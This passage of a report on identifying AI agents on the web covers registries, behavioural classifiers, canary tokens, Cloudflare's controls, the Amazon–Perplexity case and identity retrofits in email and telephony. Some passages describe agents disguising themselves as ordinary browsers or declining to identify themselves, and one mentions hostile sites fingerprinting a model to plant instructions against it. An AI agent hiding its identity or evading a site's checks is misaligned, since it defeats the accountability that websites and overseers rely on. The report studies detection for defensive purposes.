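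ARIN wrote in 2026 that signing up for RPKI "does not equal protection", because the holder still has to publish the records. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025), in *ru-RPKI-ready*, found that organisations had no common procedure for planning these records. They built a tool to help and estimated that 47% of the uncovered IPv4 blocks needed only minimal technical effort to cover. Action by ten organisations could raise global IPv4 coverage by 7%.

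Pressure from governments and industry groups also helped adoption, though its effect is hard to separate from that of ARIN's terms. *Removing Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (Testart, 2026) puts global coverage at more than half of addresses. On 26 July 2026, 67.16% of the address blocks that networks announced had a signed record, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). The share was 65.58% for IPv4 and 73.52% for the newer IPv6. The overall share had fallen slightly in a month, even though 15,000 more blocks had records, because the total number of blocks grew by 29,000. A registry of agents could easily show the same pattern, so its managers should report both the number of verified agents and their share of the total.

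The routing case supports part of the gatekeeper objection. ARIN controlled the old registrations and could attach a contract to the new proof, and address holders in its region couldn't register elsewhere. Agent operators are better off if services accept several registries. But the routing case also suggests that fairer terms wouldn't be enough, since most of the uncovered addresses belong to holders who have already signed the contract. Agent registries should let operators upgrade old entries without a new contract, and then help them complete the upgrade.

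### A rule for choosing a registry

An operator should join a registry only if it could leave with its name and keys, and services could still verify both. A name under a supplier's domain fails this test, so the operator should register its own domain, publish its keys there and have each registry point to that address. A Cloudflare entry that points to the operator's own key directory passes, although the operator would lose the Verified label on leaving. An Agent Name Service entry passes if services can still check the domain and key without that registry's log. With ERC-8004, the operator keeps the entry in its own wallet but may not be able to take its reputation to another chain.

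Before depending on a registry, the operator can check this by registering a test agent, removing the entry and seeing which services still recognise the agent. Any service that no longer does is relying on the registry alone, and the operator should ask it to accept the domain and key directly before moving real customers.

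## Recognising agents that present no credential

Signatures and registries cover only the operators that take part. A shop that receives an unsigned request under an ordinary browser's name can still look for signs that an agent sent it by comparing the visit with earlier visits whose source it knows, but this can give only a probability.

### What an unsigned visit reveals

A website can get its first clues from the connection, because the visitor's software sends an unencrypted greeting before a page loads, listing the encryption methods it supports. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that ChatGPT's agent listed 28 methods, more than most of the other tools they tested. This clue works best for hosted agents, since an agent on a user's laptop often sends the same greeting as the user's own browser.

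A request's headers can contradict each other. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that 89% of Browser Use's requests had combinations of header values that a real browser wouldn't produce.

Agents also tend to pause while a model decides what to do next. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) measured a median gap of 3.2 seconds between agents' requests on a test shop, compared with 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 for simple scripts. Xu and Li consider timing unreliable on its own because it is easy to change.

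Once a page has loaded, a script on it can read details of the browser, such as its screen size, fonts and number of processor cores, and record how the visitor scrolls, clicks and types. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that agents' pointers jumped straight to each target, while people's moved continuously. Some agents pasted whole passages of text, and those that typed left less than a hundredth of a second between keys. People typed more slowly and far less evenly.

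Many agents never produce this last kind of evidence. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) asked nine coding agents and six chat assistants to fetch a page of documentation. Thirteen of the 15 made only one or two requests. Six of the coding agents used simple download tools that don't run a page's scripts, so there was no clicking or typing to record.

### Training a classifier

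A *classifier* is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Wang and colleagues trained theirs, FP-Agent, as follows:

1. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Each visitor received a private web address, so the researchers always knew who had produced a session.
2. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. They also recruited 56 students, who used their own computers and produced 546 sessions.
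3. They turned each session into 468 numbers, of which 418 described the browser and 50 the behaviour, such as the average time between keystrokes.
4. They gave 80% of the sessions, with their labels, to an algorithm that builds many small decision trees. A tree might first ask how much the pointer's path curved and then how long the visitor held down each key. The algorithm chooses the questions that best separate the labels.
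5. They tested the result on the other 20%.

They scored the classifier with *F1*, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of sessions given a label that deserved it, and recall (R) is the share of sessions deserving a label that received it:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

FP-Agent scored 0.82 out of 1 with browser details alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1.0 with both. The score with browser details alone was lower partly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude looked identical when they ran on the same Mac, and the classifier labelled all three as Atlas.

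Detection also takes time. The score stopped improving after about a minute of browsing with both kinds of evidence, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. In the test by Kang and colleagues, the F1 score was only a little above 0.6 after three requests.

Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's free bot controls on the same seven agents. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it was trained on these agents, whereas the free controls mainly target crawlers and page fetches by chat assistants.

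### What lies behind the near-perfect scores

Kang and colleagues recorded visits by six agents, three ordinary crawlers and 30 people to seven small pages. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits. The pages contained small puzzles to bring out differences between visitors. For example, one button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Using behaviour, a classifier labelled every agent and person correctly. Its accuracy was 86% using request timing alone, 82% using headers alone and 77% using connection data alone. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had such similar connections and headers that the classifier never identified Gemini from either.

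The design of the test may have helped the classifier score perfectly. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last puzzle in all 30 runs, whereas people completed every page. The behavioural evidence included which pages a visitor had opened, so the classifier could have used this difference. The people also used a researcher's laptop, and the classifier could have learned to recognise that. Kang and colleagues repeated the test without the features most likely to reveal the source computer, and the combined score stayed perfect, but they kept the behavioural evidence.

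Xu and Li ran a harder test. They collected 720 visits to a test shop: 72 by people, 432 by scripts and 216 by agents. Some of the scripts posed as people or as agents. They trained each classifier on visits from two shopping tasks and eight people, then tested it on a third task and four different people. Four types of classifier averaged 95.8% accuracy, and the best labelled all 600 test visits correctly. All the errors were between scripts and agents, so no classifier confused a person with software.

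Under laboratory conditions, it may be possible to recognise agents without observing their behaviour. Fayolle and colleagues reached 99.3% accuracy using only the connection and browser details from a single visit. People and locally run agents used the same two Linux computers, so the classifier couldn't separate them just by recognising the machine. Using only the internet address and the first message of the encryption handshake, it identified hosted agents perfectly but confused the local ones. Locally run agents are therefore the hardest to recognise, and also among the least likely to present a credential.

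### Testing for a language model

A site that welcomes agents may still want to keep out simple scripts that flood it with junk. Xu and Li propose a challenge to block them. The site's software picks random facts, writes them into a report of about 800 words, and asks a question whose answer it can calculate from the facts. For example, the report might describe the stock of several warehouses, and the question might be which one holds the most. The visitor has to understand the report to find the answer.

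Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly on average, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. The models typically took 1.4 to 6.1 seconds per question and used 1,647 tokens on average. The site's server took about a third of a millisecond to create and check a question.

The site has to limit attempts. If the better script has a 21% chance of passing each time, it has about a 69% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A correct answer also shows only that a language model, or a patient person, answered this question. As Xu and Li point out, a script could use a model to pass once and then carry on without it. The site should therefore make each pass expire soon and cover only a few actions.

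### Tracing visitors with planted details

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shows visitors different details instead of classifying their visits. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site contained ten details, called *canary tokens*, that changed with the visitor. One visitor might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. The researchers treated a visitor as new if its combination of User-Agent name and network hadn't appeared before.

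After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", they could look up which visitor had received the version containing that detail. They required at least two matching details because each came from a pool of at least 1,000 values, so the odds of two matching by chance were about one in a million.

The method traced the sources of 18 chatbots. Six of them repeated details that the sites had served to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers, which exposed undeclared crawlers. Ten repeated details that only a search engine's crawler had received. Some of these chatbots belong to companies that don't run the search engine, so a site can block a chatbot's own crawler and still supply content for its answers.

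Planted details can link an anonymous visitor to a named product, which the classifiers can't do without labelled examples. But the evidence arrives weeks later, and only if a chatbot repeats the detail, so it can't help a shop decide how to treat a visitor at the checkout. A shop also can't vary real prices or delivery times for this purpose without misleading its customers.

### Automation, product or operator

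A visitor's behaviour can also point to the model in use, without the direct access needed to test the model's answers. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on clicks, scrolling and timing from 14 models, all running in the same browser software. The F1 score for the best-recognised model was 96%. The researchers warn that a hostile site could identify a visiting model this way and then plant instructions that work on it.

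| Method | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting visits into people, scripts and agents (Xu and Li) | Whether software, and which broad kind, controls the visit | The product, operator and principal |
| Agent fingerprints (Wang and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, Fayolle and colleagues) | The product, if the classifier trained on it | Who runs it and for whom |
| Action patterns (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | The model, within familiar browser software | The operator and principal |
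| Reading challenge (Xu and Li) | That a language model probably took part | Everything else about the visitor |
| Planted details (Seiden and colleagues) | The chatbot that used a visitor's copy of a page | Whom the visit was for |

Identifying a hosted agent also identifies its operator. If a visit really comes from ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, OpenAI is running the agent. This inference doesn't work for Browser Use or Skyvern, because anyone can download and run them. It also fails if another program resembles ChatGPT's agent closely enough to be mislabelled as that agent.

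### How many flagged visitors are people

Even a very accurate classifier flags many people if agents make up only a small share of visits. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 visits, 2% of them by agents. Its classifier detects 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

- Agents flagged: 20,000 × 0.99 = 19,800
- People flagged: 980,000 × 0.01 = 9,800
- People as a share of everyone flagged: 9,800 / 29,600 = 33%

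If the site blocked everyone its classifier flagged, a third of those blocked would be people. On a site where agents make only 0.2% of visits, the same classifier would flag 1,980 agents and 9,980 people, so 83% of those flagged would be people. To reduce the share of people among those flagged on the first site to 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The 2026 studies involved too few people to establish such a low rate. Xu and Li's test visits came from four people. The classifier tested by Kang and colleagues made no mistakes on 30 people, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10% (at the 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 people without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

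The people studied also have to resemble the site's visitors. Wang and colleagues studied undergraduates, which they acknowledge is a narrow group. Someone who fills in forms with a password manager, or who navigates by keyboard because of a disability, may look more like an agent than a student using a mouse does.

### Why the accuracy may not last

Updates can change an agent's characteristics without notice. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent's browser details varied during their experiments, and they attribute this to changes in the product. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change during a four-month study. Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions of the agents.

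**Unfamiliar tasks** also reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details kept it above 0.93, but the agents ran on the same computers and cloud systems as in training.

**New agents** are a more basic problem, because these classifiers can assign only labels they have learned. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could detect that a model was unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, most models scored above 0.6, which is weak. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, scored below 0.5 on three of four sets of tasks. When the researchers ran familiar models in different browser software, identification fell almost to chance. Training on both kinds of software brought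 the F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

**Imitation** makes detection resemble an arms race. Some agents already try to look like people, but Fayolle and colleagues found that so far these disguises have tended to introduce inconsistencies that make agents easier to detect. Wang and colleagues expect the gap between agents and people to narrow. When Lugoloobi and colleagues altered their agents' behaviour, detection accuracy dropped sharply, but retraining on the altered behaviour largely restored it. A site that relies on a classifier therefore has to keep collecting labelled visits, and it may not notice a new disguise until it has examples of it.

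### Using a probability

A classifier is better at counting unsigned agents than at judging any one visitor, because a site can correct a total for known error rates. In the example, the classifier flagged 2.96% of visits. The site can estimate the true share of agents like this:

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0296 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.02

This recovers the 2% without identifying which flagged visitors are agents. But the estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the false-alarm rate were really 2%, the same number of flags would mean only about 1% of visits came from agents.

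A site can test its classifier on agents that sign their requests by hiding the signatures and measuring the share of agents it still flags. It can measure false alarms on visits by staff and volunteers. The first test will probably overstate the detection rate, because most signed visits come from hosted agents, which are easier to recognise than self-run ones.

The other good use is deciding when to ask for a credential. Xu and Li suggest that a site score its confidence that a visitor is an agent from 0 to 100, with a separate minimum for each action. If the score is too low for an action reserved for agents, the site asks for more evidence. A lamp shop that asks agents for identification only at the checkout could do the reverse and ask whenever a visitor's score is high. A person flagged by mistake could instead confirm the order with a code sent to their phone, which would delay the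 purchase by a few seconds but not block it.

Xu and Li's score is 100 for either a passed reading challenge or a verified signature. A shop should record the two separately, since only the signature provides any information about the operator.

This kind of inference is already in wide use. In July 2026, Cloudflare began offering its customers Precursor, a page script that follows a visitor's behaviour throughout a session and updates the site's estimate of whether the visitor is a bot. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) says that Precursor can also recheck visitors who passed an earlier test if their behaviour changes. To find agents, the script has to observe every visitor, including people. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots, says user privacy protected* calls this a significant expansion of monitoring, since participating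 sites add the script to every page. A site could reduce the monitoring by running such scripts only where it might act on the result, such as at login and checkout.

A shop should keep the classifier's result out of any record of who placed an order. If Chloe disputes her camera order, a 97% classifier score can't replace a signature, because it shows only that the visit resembled earlier visits by one operator's agent. The operator could reasonably reply that some other program made the visit.

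## Getting services to require identity

A shop gains little by asking suspected agents for a credential if most agents have none to show. Operators get no benefit from giving their agents a signature that websites don't check, so each side can reasonably wait for the other.

Suppose checking signatures costs the shop $300 a year and saves it $10 a year in fraud and mistaken blocks for each percentage point of agent visits that are signed. The shop then breaks even when 30% of agent visits are signed. In Arkose's data, only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions had a verified identity. At that rate, the shop would save $23 a year. If its content delivery network does the checking and the cost falls to $20 a year, the shop gains from the first year. Agent operators have a similar threshold for signing, which depends on how many websites treat signed requests better than unsigned ones.

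Checking identity can also help services before many agents sign their requests. *AI Bot Cosplay*, from the network company Fastly, reports that about 6.3 million requests in one day falsely claimed to come from AI bots while searching its customers' sites for credentials and other private files. Fastly caught them by checking whether each request's internet address belonged to the company it named. Most of the requests came from a single campaign, so the total is a poor measure of how many such attackers there are, and Fastly sells the filter that stops them. Still, the impostors reached more than 100,000 sites, and any site that admitted bots based only on the name they gave would have let them in.

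Many operators already publish the address lists this check needs. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (2026) includes official lists for OpenAI's and Anthropic's main bots, and for the browser that Anthropic runs on its own servers for users. Requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends from a user's own device remain unverified. An address check also catches only visitors that falsely use a known agent's name, so it misses an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser.

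### Who can break the circle

Chan and colleagues found three groups that want agents to carry IDs and can pressure operators to supply them: governments, services, and the other people and businesses that deal with agents.

Governments want to investigate fraud, and they already require identity checks for some financial transactions. They could also require banks to obtain an ID from any agent that makes a large transaction. Operators who want their agents to make these transactions would then have to get IDs for them. The legal duty would fall on a few thousand companies that regulators already supervise, instead of on everyone who runs an agent.

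Services could build an interface that is easier for agents to use than web pages, and open it only to agents with IDs. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, agents often failed at ordinary web pages, so a reliable interface was a strong incentive to get an ID. But an agent without an ID can still use the web page, or a connector that somebody else wrote. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the service itself, for example by limiting how many requests a visitor without an ID can make. People would rarely reach a limit that would stop an agent from comparing thousands of prices. Agents now handle ordinary pages much better than in 2024, so the special interface is a weaker incentive and the limit matters more.

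A service could also ask for an ID from any visitor that fails a test meant for humans. Chan and colleagues considered this only a temporary measure because software was already getting better at passing such tests.

The third group can refuse to deal with unidentified agents. A large company could do so on its own, and software could do it for individuals, much as browsers warn people about websites without encryption. A few browser makers could show that warning to nearly every web user, but no single program handles the traffic between all agents and all services. The closest equivalents are the networks that filter traffic for millions of websites.

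### Cloudflare's defaults

On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare replaced its single switch for blocking AI bots with separate controls for search, AI training and agents. It recommends that new sites block agents on pages with ads, and that new sites without ads admit them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, existing sites that had used the old switch also moved to blocking agents on pages with ads.

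An agent can't get past this setting by identifying itself. According to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*, it blocks both programs that fetch pages for chat assistants and agents that operate a browser. Cloudflare can apply it only to visitors it recognises as agents, so an operator that signs its agent's requests makes the agent easier to block, while an agent that imitates Chrome may get through. That probably explains why, in the test by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself.

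Cloudflare offered the operators of search crawlers better terms. Under its July plan, a site that blocked AI training would also have blocked the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, which collect pages for both search and training. After talks with the companies, Cloudflare created a label, "Accountable", for operators that meet four conditions or commit to meeting them by a certain date. They must let sites refuse AI training, let them refuse AI summaries, show them how their pages are used, and confirm that refusing training won't affect search ranking. All three companies earned the label within 11 weeks, and their crawlers can still visit for search when a site disallows training.

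It is hard to tell how much of this the July threat achieved, because Google already offered a way to refuse training. But the label shows how a network could reward agents for identifying themselves. A site could admit agents to its pages with ads if their operators signed every request and accepted limits on their use of the content. The September settings include no such arrangement for agents.

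According to Rijo, Cloudflare is already running the continual checks on verified bots that it announced in October, but only internally. The checks cover how a bot responds to notices to slow down and to robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Cloudflare judges a bot's record over time because a single request is little evidence of whether the bot's operator keeps its promises. It plans to publish the resulting trust bands on Radar, its public statistics site.

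These measures suit crawlers better than agents. According to Search Engine Journal's list, when a user asks ChatGPT for a page, the fetch may bypass robots.txt. If Cloudflare counts such visits as violations, a well-behaved agent could end up in a low band. Otherwise, the band will be of little use for judging agents. A bot could also obey both rules and still buy the wrong camera with Chloe's card.

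### Amazon and Perplexity

An operator has a good reason to hide its agent if the service will block the agent once it identifies itself. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A shopping agent that identified itself would therefore still break the terms by entering a customer's account.

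Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant a User-Agent name that would let Amazon identify and block it, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

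The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to click. The user's browser then contacts Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

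The ruling doesn't give agents a right to remain anonymous. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Courts can enforce such terms. In an earlier data-scraping case, LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ under the hacking law, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

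Enforcing the terms against users is less attractive, because a shop that sues customers for using a prohibited browser is likely to lose them. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what Perplexity's victory means for the people who use its assistant, since Amazon's contract is with them.

The decision may also favour the agents that are hardest to retrofit. Perplexity won because its browser agent contacts Amazon from the user's device, where signing is impractical. A hosted agent can sign its requests easily, but it contacts Amazon from its operator's servers, and Ropes & Gray warn that a court could treat that operator differently.

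Amazon went further on 20 September, when it began blocking Muse, Meta's hosted agent, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Muse lost access even though it didn't identify itself, because Amazon recognised it anyway.

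The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is ongoing, and no court has yet decided whether an agent must tell a website what it is.

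### How email providers made authentication a condition of delivery

Email senders and receivers waited on each other in the same way for many years. Email originally let anyone put any sender's address on a message, and engineers added three protections while the old system kept running. SPF, first published in 2006, lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM, from 2007, adds a signature that the receiver checks with a public key published under the sender's domain, much as Web Bot Auth does for web requests. DMARC, from 2012, connects these checks to the sender's address that the reader sees and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

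Large mailbox providers eventually began requiring authentication instead of leaving it to senders. Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022, and said the following year that the number of unauthenticated messages its users received had fallen by 75%. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, to take effect in February 2024. Anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses had to use all three protections. Google first returned temporary errors for a small share of the messages that broke the rules, then began rejecting some of them in April. It later reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. Microsoft adopted similar rules for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025.

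These figures come from Google and count unauthenticated messages, not fraudulent ones. A spammer can buy a domain and authenticate every message from it, so Google also told bulk senders to keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.3%. Cloudflare similarly keeps checking bots after it has verified them.

The email case suggests that a few large receivers can get millions of senders to comply within months, once the standards exist and the receivers announce a date. Reaching that point took more than a decade after DKIM appeared. The threshold also helped, because it put the strictest rules on organisations with the staff to follow them and an easier rule on people running home mail servers.

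An email provider can reject unsigned messages because everything it receives is email, so a missing signature is obvious. A website can't do the same, because almost all web requests are unsigned, including those from people's browsers. A shop that rejected every unsigned request would lose its human customers, so it can demand a signature only from visitors it already knows or suspects to be agents.

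The other difference is that bulk senders badly wanted to reach Gmail, and authentication gave honest ones a better chance of delivery. Identifying itself can instead get an honest agent blocked. Amazon, for example, doesn't want Comet in its store even when Comet identifies itself. Before services copy the mailbox providers' deadline, they need to offer identified agents something that unidentified ones can't get.

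### What standards bodies have offered so far

Standards bodies can make it easier for services to ask agents for identity, but someone else has to require agents to provide it. NIST published a draft concept paper on agent identity on 5 February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that in November the agency was still planning the project described in the draft. The project is meant to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents, log them in and limit what they may do.

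A working demonstration would help companies that are willing but unsure which standards to combine. However, it wouldn't oblige any service to check credentials, and its first stage leaves out the untrusted outside agents that public websites most need to identify.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a research agenda, so it can recommend work on agent identity but can't require operators to issue credentials or websites to check them.

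Proof, an identity verification company, has released x401, a protocol that lets any online service ask for proof of who authorised an agent's actions. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that the answer could include the person's age, employer or authority to sign for a company. Proof intends to submit the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. The protocol is useful because a shop that wants proof of authority otherwise has to design its own way of asking for it. But Proof also supplies the first live service that can answer these requests, so it benefits if others adopt the protocol.

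### What governments require

Few of the government measures that people cite on agent identity oblige an agent to identify itself to a website.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's digital identities for agents | A plan | Nothing yet |
| China's standard for connecting agents | An announced national standard in seven parts | A common identity framework that companies can build on |
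| EU AI Act, duty to inform people | In application since 2 August 2026 | Telling a person that they are dealing with an AI |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Records, human oversight and registration, among other duties |

**China's standard** deals most directly with agents. It aims to create a unified system for managing the identities of all AI agents, so they can connect safely across companies' systems. Biometric Update, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the standard's seven parts would give companies standard components they could adopt. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, and most are recommended, so the announcement alone doesn't show that a shop must turn away an agent without an identity. Biometric Update also briefly mentions Estonia's plan to give agents digital identities, but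 the plan creates no duty until Estonia turns it into law.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers an agent that telephones a restaurant to book a table, but the agent could comply by announcing that it is an AI, without naming its operator or principal. The rule probably doesn't cover an agent that fills in the restaurant's online booking form, because that agent isn't dealing directly with a person.

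The Act's duty to inform people has no exemption for older systems, so it has covered existing agents since August. The Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated pictures, sound and text, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply.

High-risk systems have much longer to comply. These include systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, so a recruiter's agent may count as high-risk, while a shopping agent normally doesn't. The duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for the other, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system that is on the market before its duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and the cut-off for this exemption appears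 to move with the postponed dates. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were exempt until then.

This exemption can discourage operators from adding identity to old agents. The operator of an old recruiting agent, for example, has a reason to leave its design alone, because a significant change would bring the full set of duties. Signing the agent's requests probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against touching the system. Legislators who want old agents to carry identity could state in the law that adding it doesn't end the exemption.

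### How the United States required signed caller identification

U.S. law has already required telephone companies to carry out a retrofit. Caller identification had the same weakness as the User-Agent header, because a caller could display almost any number. In December 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, directing the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require STIR/SHAKEN, a system for signing calls.

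The caller's telephone company signs each call and states how much it knows about the call's origin. At the highest level, it knows the customer and confirms that the customer may use the number. At the middle level, it knows the customer but can't confirm their right to use the number. At the lowest, it knows only where the call entered its network. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the result to warn its customer or help decide whether to block the call.

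Large companies had to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and many smaller ones had until June 2023. Older telephone equipment couldn't carry the signature, so the FCC gave companies a continuing extension for that equipment as long as they worked on a solution. A call that crossed old equipment anywhere on its way lost its signature, even when the companies at both ends had upgraded.

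The results were modest. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, found in 2024 that roughly 40% of calls still had a signature when they reached the receiving company. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion automated calls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls did fall by more than half over the same period, but regulators were also prosecuting callers and cutting off companies that carried illegal traffic, so signing can't explain the whole decline. In April 2025, the FCC proposed to end the extension for old equipment.

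Many automated calls are also legal, and a dishonest caller can rent a number and get a valid signature for it. The signature makes the caller easier to trace but doesn't stop the call.

The telephone case shows the risk of open-ended exemptions for agent identity. One old link in the chain removed the proof for everyone who depended on it, and its owner had little reason to fix it quickly. The routing case shows a related problem, because most of the addresses without valid records belonged to holders who faced no contractual obstacle. A law on agent identity should give each exemption an end date and require intermediaries to pass on signatures that they can't check.

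Identifying agents takes less new equipment than the telephone comparison implies. A Web Bot Auth signature is three lines of text in an ordinary web request, so an operator doesn't need a new network to carry it. But an identity requirement is harder to enforce for agents, because every telephone call starts with a company that knows its customer and answers to a regulator. A self-run agent has no such company behind it, and its user can run the same software from any country.

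The three levels would transfer well to AI agents. A cloud browser company could sign one kind of statement for a customer whose business it has checked, another for a customer who has only a verified payment card, and a third for traffic it only passes on. A bank could then accept the first and refuse the third, instead of accepting or refusing all traffic from the platform.

### Agents that people run themselves

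If services start to require identity, OpenClaw's users could lose access even when they have done nothing wrong, because they have no operator to sign for them or answer complaints. Chan and colleagues warn that such users would be locked out or forced to use a company's agent. If they switched, large operators would gain customers from a rule meant to improve safety.

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy modeled on Let's Encrypt. Before that service opened in 2015, the owner of a small website usually had to buy an encryption certificate and install it by hand. With Let's Encrypt, a program on the owner's server requests the certificate, proves control of the domain by publishing a value the service chose, and renews the certificate before it expires. The certificate is free, and the owner has to do almost nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest building something similar into the software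 people use to run their own agents, so that it requests an ID and attaches it to the agent's messages.

For an agent, the procedure could go like this:

1. When the user installs the software, it creates a key pair and keeps the private key away from the model.
2. It sends the public key to the issuing service, along with proof of a domain if the user has one.
3. The service returns a signed ID that is valid for a few weeks.
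4. The software signs each consequential request with the private key and attaches the ID.
5. It renews the ID automatically for as long as the user runs the agent.

Let's Encrypt confirms that somebody controls a domain, but most people who run an agent at home don't have one. For them, a free automated issuing service could confirm only that the same key is still in use. A shop would learn that an agent has placed six orders before without trouble, but not who runs it. This is still useful, in the same way as an account code from a large operator.

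Free issuance also helps abusers. Someone whose ID has a bad record can discard it and request another within seconds. The issuing service could limit the number of new IDs for each internet address, but many honest people share an address and attackers rent thousands. It is better for services to place little trust in new IDs. A shop might let an unfamiliar agent spend $50, raise the limit after several undisputed orders, and ask the user to confirm anything larger personally. An ID with a good history would then be worth stealing or buying, so the user's software has to protect the key well.

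Chan and colleagues also note that people could get around any ID system by lending an ID to someone else, or by buying something with it and passing on the goods, as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager. Lending carries some risk, because the borrower's misconduct stays on the lender's record, but services can hardly trace what happens to goods after they are bought. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence, especially since an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the system failed.

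### Requiring identity only for consequential acts

Services can avoid much of this harm by requiring identity in fewer places. Chan and colleagues would focus the requirement on acts that directly affect the world. Their main examples are moving significant sums of money (by buying goods, trading shares or making transfers) and contacting people (through telephone services, messaging systems or websites that hire workers for small tasks). An agent with a telephone line can deceive thousands of people in a day, and the telephone service is well placed to ask for an ID before connecting the agent's first call.

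If the websites that Cequence protects had required an ID for every login, booking, purchase and account change, established agents could still have made 87% of their November visits without one. People who run their own agents could still use them to read and compare, and would need an ID only when the agent committed them to something.

Some harms involve neither money nor human contact. A crawler can overload a small website without buying anything, and an agent can look for exposed passwords just by reading. Limiting the number of requests deals with the first problem. The second calls for ordinary security, because a file of passwords shouldn't be public to any visitor.

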